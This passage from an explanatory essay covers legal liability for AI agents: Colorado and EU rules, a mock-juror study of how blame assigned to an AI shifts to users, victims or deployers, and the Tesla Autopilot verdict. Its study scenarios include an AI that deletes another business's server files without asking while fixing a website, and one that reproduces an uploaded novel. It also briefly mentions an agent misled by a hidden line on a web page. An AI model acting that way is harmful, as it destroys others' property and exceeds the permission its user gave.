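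Small deployers have more reason to worry about Colorado's law. If the vendor was careful and the court ignores the content author, the clinic's bill rises from 40,000 to 100,000, although the clinic has done nothing worse. In the law's defense, the clinic did let an agent rank patients without checking the result. The ban on shifting liability by contract should also help small deployers, since vendors usually write the contracts. But the clinic could hardly have known about a hidden line on someone else's web page, and a bill for the whole loss seems too high. A court could avoid this by counting the author's share, but then the patient would not receive most of her compensation.

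Other critics think lawmakers have done too little. The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove carelessness, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and argues for a new attempt. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are divided, and quotes a Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative".

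The charger is a memorable example of a defective product, but the product directive already covers a charger that burns down a house, as well as an AI agent that injures someone. An agent that empties a customer's savings account or wipes a bakery's invoices would better show why Europe needs another law, because the victim then has to rely on contracts and ordinary negligence.

No court appears to have applied California's section by early December 2026. The EU's rules and Colorado's had not yet begun to apply.

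## Mock jurors who may no longer blame the AI

An American jury can't assign an AI system a share of the fault, because nobody can sue it. Jurors may blame it anyway, and a verdict form doesn't show which of the remaining parties receives that blame. In a November 2026 experiment, Nguyen and colleagues first let 199 mock jurors in the United States blame the AI, then told them they couldn't and recorded who received its share.

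### Four accidents and three rounds

Participants first practiced a simplified legal test of fault, which combined carelessness, but-for causation and foreseeability. Each participant then judged two of four stories. Every story ended with a $100,000 loss and a lawsuit against the AI's user and the company behind the AI. The study calls this company the deployer, although it was also the vendor that built the AI.

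- In the kidnapping story, a fan fakes an influencer's cries for help, using an AI for one recording and ordinary software for the others, and shares them on a forum. A stranger plays one to her husband, who pays a ransom.
- In the weight-loss story, a man with kidney trouble follows an AI's diet plan, which a friend got for him, and adds the friend's own advice to fast once a week. He ignores the AI's warning to see a doctor first, and the fasting damages his kidneys.
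- In the manuscript story, an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI, which later reproduces long passages for strangers. The publisher cancels the book deal.
- In the data story, a restaurant owner asks an AI to fix his slow website. The AI finds the server full and deletes older files without asking. Most belong to a neighbor's electronics store, and the neighbor, who managed the server, had ignored two emails recommending backups.

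The data story resembles the bakery's case without the content author. In the kidnapping story, the stranger who committed the fraud was not on the list, so participants couldn't blame him.

In the first round, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. In the second, they learned that the AI is not a legal person and divided the fault among the other three. In the third, they learned rules that turn percentages of fault into money and divided the fault again. They could see their earlier answers throughout.

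All the participants were online volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree, and each worked alone. Another 94 people opened the survey but didn't finish it, so those who did were probably more patient with arithmetic and careful reading than most jurors. Real jurors also hear lawyers argue and have to persuade each other. A single juror who asks who built the AI might change how the others treat its share of the blame. Nobody suggested a comparison for the AI in this experiment, so it shows what people do with that share when no lawyer has offered them one.

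### A third of participants blamed the AI

Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. If each person's answers to a story count as one verdict, participants blamed the AI in 97 of 389 verdicts. Blame was most common in the manuscript (40%) and data (37%) stories, where the AI had done something harmful. It was less common in the kidnapping story (16%), where nobody could show that the stranger had used the AI's recording, and in the weight-loss story (10%), where a doctor testified that the AI's diet plan was safe.

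Some participants treated the AI as independent of the company. In the data story, one gave the AI 65% of the blame for deleting files "without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35% in the same story, despite remarking that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it, which is a reason to blame the deployer.

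Seeing AI as human-like barely predicted how much fault participants assigned to the AI. At the end of the study, they rated how well the AI systems they use can plan and control themselves, and how far these systems can feel pain and pleasure. The correlation with the AI's share of fault was 0.12 for the first pair of questions and 0.11 for the second, and neither differs reliably from zero.

Epstein and colleagues found stronger correlations in their first experiment on the ghost pictures, but they asked about the AI in the story, while Nguyen and colleagues asked about products such as ChatGPT. Two-thirds of the mock jurors also rated both pain and pleasure at zero, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. A lawyer choosing jurors would therefore learn little by asking how human they find their chatbot. This experiment did not test whether a human-like description of the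 AI on trial would affect jurors.

### Where the AI's share went

In the first round, participants P167, P099 and P033 each assigned 10% of the blame in the manuscript story to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They disagreed about what to do with the AI's 15%.

| | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, with 15% for the AI | 10 | 40 | 35 |
| P167, second round | 10 | 55 | 35 |
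| P099, second round | 12 | 47 | 41 |
| P033, second round | 25 | 30 | 45 |

Nguyen and colleagues call blame that goes to the victim or the user "leakage" and measure it in two ways. The absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take on the AI's whole share. By this measure, P167's verdict had no leakage and P099's had 8 points, 6 to the user and 2 to the victim. P033 added 15 points to the victim's share and 10 to the user's, and lowered the deployer's.

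The proportional measure assumes that the three remaining parties keep their shares relative to one another. Their shares totaled 85 points, so each is divided by 0.85, which gives about 12% for the victim, 47% for the deployer and 41% for the user. P099 divided the blame this way, so that verdict shows no leakage. P033's verdict still does, because the victim received 25% and the user 45%, both above their proportional shares.

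By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts (73%), only to the user in 31, only to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure, it leaked in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%), only to the user in 13, only to the victim in 10 and to both in 3. The researchers left two verdicts that had given the AI all the fault out of the proportional measure.

The 73% is how often the deployer would avoid paying part of the AI's share if the law were meant to make the deployer pay all of it. It is poor evidence that jurors changed their minds about anyone. Shares have to add up to 100, as in Joo's third study, so jurors will usually raise the user's percentage once the AI is gone, even if they think no worse of the user than before. Rescaling the remaining shares to total 100 could account for what the victim and the user gained in roughly 45 of the 71 verdicts.

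The 27% measures how often jurors came to see the victim or the user as more at fault *compared with the deployer*. Some of these changes may be ordinary second thoughts. The verdicts that had assigned the AI no blame could show how often people revise their answers when nothing forces them to, but the analysis of leakage covers only the verdicts that blamed the AI.

Percentages of fault are also rough. Participants' answers about duty and capacity, the questions in the path model of blame, predicted well which party would get more fault. But when a participant gave identical answers about two parties, their shares of fault were within 10 points of each other in only 37% of cases. A juror can apparently change a party's share by several points without changing her view of the facts.

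### What an employer or a manufacturer would owe

The employee and product comparisons both support the absolute measure if the deployer is the employer or the manufacturer. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, someone who is vicariously liable for another person's wrong takes on that person's entire share of the fault, which lawyers call imputed fault.

In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a labor union gave an employee, Tina Johnson, a car so that she could reach work sites at any hour (Panella, 2021). Her husband, who was drunk and had lost his license decades earlier, drove it into Keith Spencer, a pedestrian in Philadelphia, and left him permanently disabled. The jury assigned 36% of the liability to the husband, 19% to Tina Johnson and 45% to the union, and awarded Spencer nearly $13 million.

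Under Pennsylvania's Fair Share Act, defendants generally pay only their own shares of the damages, but a defendant with at least 60% of the fault can be made to pay everything. The trial judge ordered the union to pay its 45%, about $5.8 million. On appeal, Judge Jack Panella added the employee's 19%, and the total of 64% made the union liable for the whole award.

The rule of imputed fault made the union, as Tina Johnson's employer, responsible for her 19% share of the fault. The union could also have to pay the husband's 36%, although he had never worked for it, because joint and several liability lets a victim collect the full amount from any one of several wrongdoers.

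Panella's second reason was that the Fair Share Act applies only when the victim's own carelessness is in question, and nobody had accused Spencer of any. Panella didn't need this reason to decide the case, but Marshall Dennehey's *Reshaping Applicability of the Pennsylvania Fair Share Act* reports that the state's courts have treated it as binding. The 60% threshold therefore matters mainly when the victim may share the fault, as in all four of the mock jurors' stories.

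Comparing an AI agent to a product also supports holding its maker responsible, but for a different reason. In a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, the California judge Roger Traynor argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. That reasoning would apply to most AI companies, but no American state has enacted strict liability specifically for AI.

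As in the gym case, the employee comparison doesn't settle who the employer is. Nguyen and colleagues assume it is the deployer, but a juror might choose the restaurant owner because he set the AI its task, and would then have reason to give him the AI's share of the blame. Some of the 31 verdicts in which only the user gained blame may reflect this reasoning. It can't explain the verdicts in which the victim gained blame, because neither comparison makes the victim responsible for the AI.

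The study also treats the developer and the deployer as one company, so jurors don't have to choose which of them takes on the AI's share of the blame. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the two can settle their shares by contract. That is a reasonable simplification when both can pay, but it hides the difficulty jurors would face in making that choice if a small clinic used a large vendor's agent.

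An employer is liable only for an employee's wrongful acts, but some participants blamed an AI that had done nothing wrong. One of them, judging the weight-loss story, gave the AI's share of the blame to the company because "its creator should bear the burden". The deployer received 30% of the fault, even though its AI had given a safe diet plan and a clear warning. Imputing the AI's share to the deployer would make it pay damages for the juror's mistake.

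Imputed fault also normally requires a finding that the employee was at fault, which a jury can't make about an AI. In *Spencer*, the jury had at least found Tina Johnson negligent. Caffrey, Palumbos and colleagues (2026) report in *Pennsylvania Supreme Court to Review Issues Regarding Vicarious Liability* that Pennsylvania's highest court agreed in July to decide whether a hospital can be vicariously liable for its staff when the jury has not expressly found a specific, named person at fault. If the court requires such a finding, it would be harder to treat an AI as an employee there, although the case itself concerns people.

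### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people working with automated systems can act like a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, even if that person had little control, and the technology keeps its reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers reported human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water's level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

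Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. News reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but the ones on this plane had not yet been replaced. The pilots had also spent most of their working hours watching the automation fly, which prepared them poorly for an emergency.

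Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. An operator is more likely to be blamed when the accident is sudden and public, and when she appears to have had a chance to step in.

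The user is the nearest human in the mock jurors' stories, so in verdicts where the user's share of blame rose by more than rescaling alone would produce, blame moved in the direction Elish describes. But her operators had little control, while the editor who uploaded his friend's novel could easily have asked first, so a juror who raised his share wasn't necessarily misplacing blame. Blame also moved to victims, who were not operating anything, and Elish was writing about public perceptions, not legal liability. An experiment could test her idea by varying how much control the user had, for example by comparing a bookkeeper who has to approve three deletions with one who has to approve three hundred in an hour.

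In August 2025, a real jury divided fault between a driver and the maker of an automated system. George McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot in Florida in 2019 when he dropped his phone and looked for it on the floor. His car ran a stop sign and killed Naibel Benavides Leon. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla had blamed McGee, while the victims' lawyers had criticized the name "Autopilot", the system's weak checks on whether drivers were paying attention, and Tesla's decision to let it run on roads it was not designed for.

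The jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver, the nearest human, but still ordered Tesla to pay more than $42 million for its third, plus $200 million in punitive damages. A driver who was 67% at fault and sued Tesla over his own injuries would recover nothing in most states, as Marquette University Law School notes. Nobody knows how much fault the jurors would have assigned to Autopilot itself, or whose share it would have reduced.

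The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed, and the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* supports the company's request for a reversal.

### Learning what the percentages cost

In the third round, a third of the mock jurors learned rules that divide the loss in proportion to fault. Each of the others learned one of four rules with a threshold. Two of these deny the victim any compensation, one if the victim is at fault at all and the other if the victim is at least 50% at fault. The other two make the deployer liable for the user's share as well as its own, one if the deployer is at least 1% at fault and the other if it is at least 51% at fault. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know whether jurors would adjust the percentages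 of fault they assigned to get the victim paid.

Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed the threshold the juror had just learned, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had learned no such rule. None of the four rules had a detectable effect alone. With all four combined, verdicts favoring the victim became about 4 percentage points more common (p = .036).

Participants who crossed a threshold didn't mention money when they explained why. One raised the deployer's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming the company had led the user to think the manuscript would be safe, though the story contained no such assurance. Another lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before. These are only a few people, but they show how a juror can reach the result she wants and then find facts to support it.

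Juries in real trials may do this more often. Best and Donohue (2012), in *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes*, analyzed nearly a thousand negligence suits and found that juries were substantially less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in places where that would bar the victim from any compensation. Part of the difference could arise because lawyers there have good reason to turn down clients likely to pass the threshold. But the mock jurors also had unusually little reason to adjust their answers, since they had no injured person in front of them and the screen reminded them of their earlier answers.

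### A proposal to share the bill

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that American legislators bring back joint and several liability for cases where two or more parties carelessly deployed or used generative AI and together caused a single accidental harm. Nevada and Oregon still apply this rule to toxic spills, although defendants in most other negligence cases there pay only their own shares.

The three verdicts on the manuscript show what the proposal would do. Suppose the editor has no money, so the author can collect only from the deployer, and the author's own share of the blame reduces what he can claim.

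| Juror | Deployer pays only its own share | Deployer pays for both if it has at least 51% | Deployer pays for both if it has any fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | $55,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| P099 | $47,000 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| P033 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The proposal corresponds to the last column. It largely fixes the problem when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but does nothing when blame shifts to the victim, which is why P033's verdict still costs the author $15,000 more than P167's. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which would affect the 23 verdicts where only the victim gained blame. They also accept that the rule could burden small AI companies and slow them down, but think stronger incentives for safety justify this.

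They take the rarity of threshold crossings as a sign that jurors wouldn't invent fault to make a rich company pay. The evidence for this is thin. The estimated effect of their proposed rule is less than 1 percentage point, but the data are compatible with an increase of more than 7 points. Participants also never learned which party had money, which a real jury can usually guess.

The rule would apply to careless users as well as deployers. A hospital that was 5% at fault could have to pay almost the whole loss if the start-up that sold it the AI agent had gone bankrupt.

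Legislators could instead let jurors assign the AI a share of the blame and have the judge add it to the deployer's, as Panella did with Tina Johnson's 19%. P167, P099 and P033 would then have reached the same verdict, with 55% for the deployer and no change for the author or the editor. But the deployer in the weight-loss story would have to pay whenever jurors blamed its AI for a diet that hurt nobody, unless the judge first asked whether a human who gave the same advice would have been careless.
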